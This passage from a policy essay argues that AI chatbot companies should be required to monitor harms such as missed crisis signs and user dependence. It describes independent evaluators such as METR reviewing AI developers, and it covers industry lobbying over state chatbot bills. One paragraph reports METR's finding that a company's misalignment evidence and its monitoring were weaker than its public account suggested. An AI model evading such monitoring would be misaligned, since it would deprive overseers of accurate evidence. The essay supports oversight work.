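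The best reply is to require companies to monitor. If the law specifies which outcomes a company must measure and how often, a company that fails to measure them breaks the law. Regulators can also test how well a company detects danger. For example, they could send its chatbot 1,000 scripted conversations, 100 of them with signs of a crisis, and count how many of the 100 it catches. If a company reported few referrals and caught only 20, regulators would have reason to attribute the low number of referrals to poor detection rather than a safe product.

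Some legal protection might also help. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional mistake if they report it within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA. A law could similarly reduce the fine for a company that finds a problem, reports it promptly and fixes it. The protection should not stop injured users from suing, or cover a company that knew about a harm and did nothing.

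### Outside evaluators

In late 2026, outsiders gained much deeper access to two leading AI companies. Anthropic announced in October that six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

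METR's reviews of Anthropic show why access to unpublished evidence matters. In its October review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but called the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. METR also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

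Redaction is a more serious problem. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason to keep research methods secret, but it would seldom justify hiding whether users had become lonelier. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep usage data private, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. A law could let them remove such details from the public report if they give the regulator a complete copy. The evaluators should also be free to state whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusions.

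Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end their access. A regulator could make AI evaluators similarly independent by choosing them and paying them from a levy on AI companies. It would also need psychologists and epidemiologists to study dependence, because the present evaluators mainly study dangerous capabilities and misalignment.

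### The dispute over scope

Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies want to word these bills to exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill whose disclosure rules for children apply only if a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Some safety advocates call this a loophole, because a company could suspect that a user was 13 and avoid finding out.

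In California, an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed a version of SB 243 that included independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law does not include them, though lobbying may not have been the reason. Industry groups also fought AB 1064, a bill on children's AI companions that the governor vetoed in October 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills* quotes the head of the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, as saying that the bill's definition would cover almost every AI tool. The bill would also have restricted companions that put validating a user's beliefs above accuracy, and another group objected that this restriction was subjective.

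These are reasonable objections to a ban, since a broad one could take useful homework tools away from children. They are weaker against monitoring, because people can keep using a product while researchers study its effects. Limiting the monitoring duty to products sold as companions would leave out Hailey, who used ChatGPT. A better rule would apply to any large assistant that many people use for personal advice, and companies can already use a tool like Clio to measure how common that use is.
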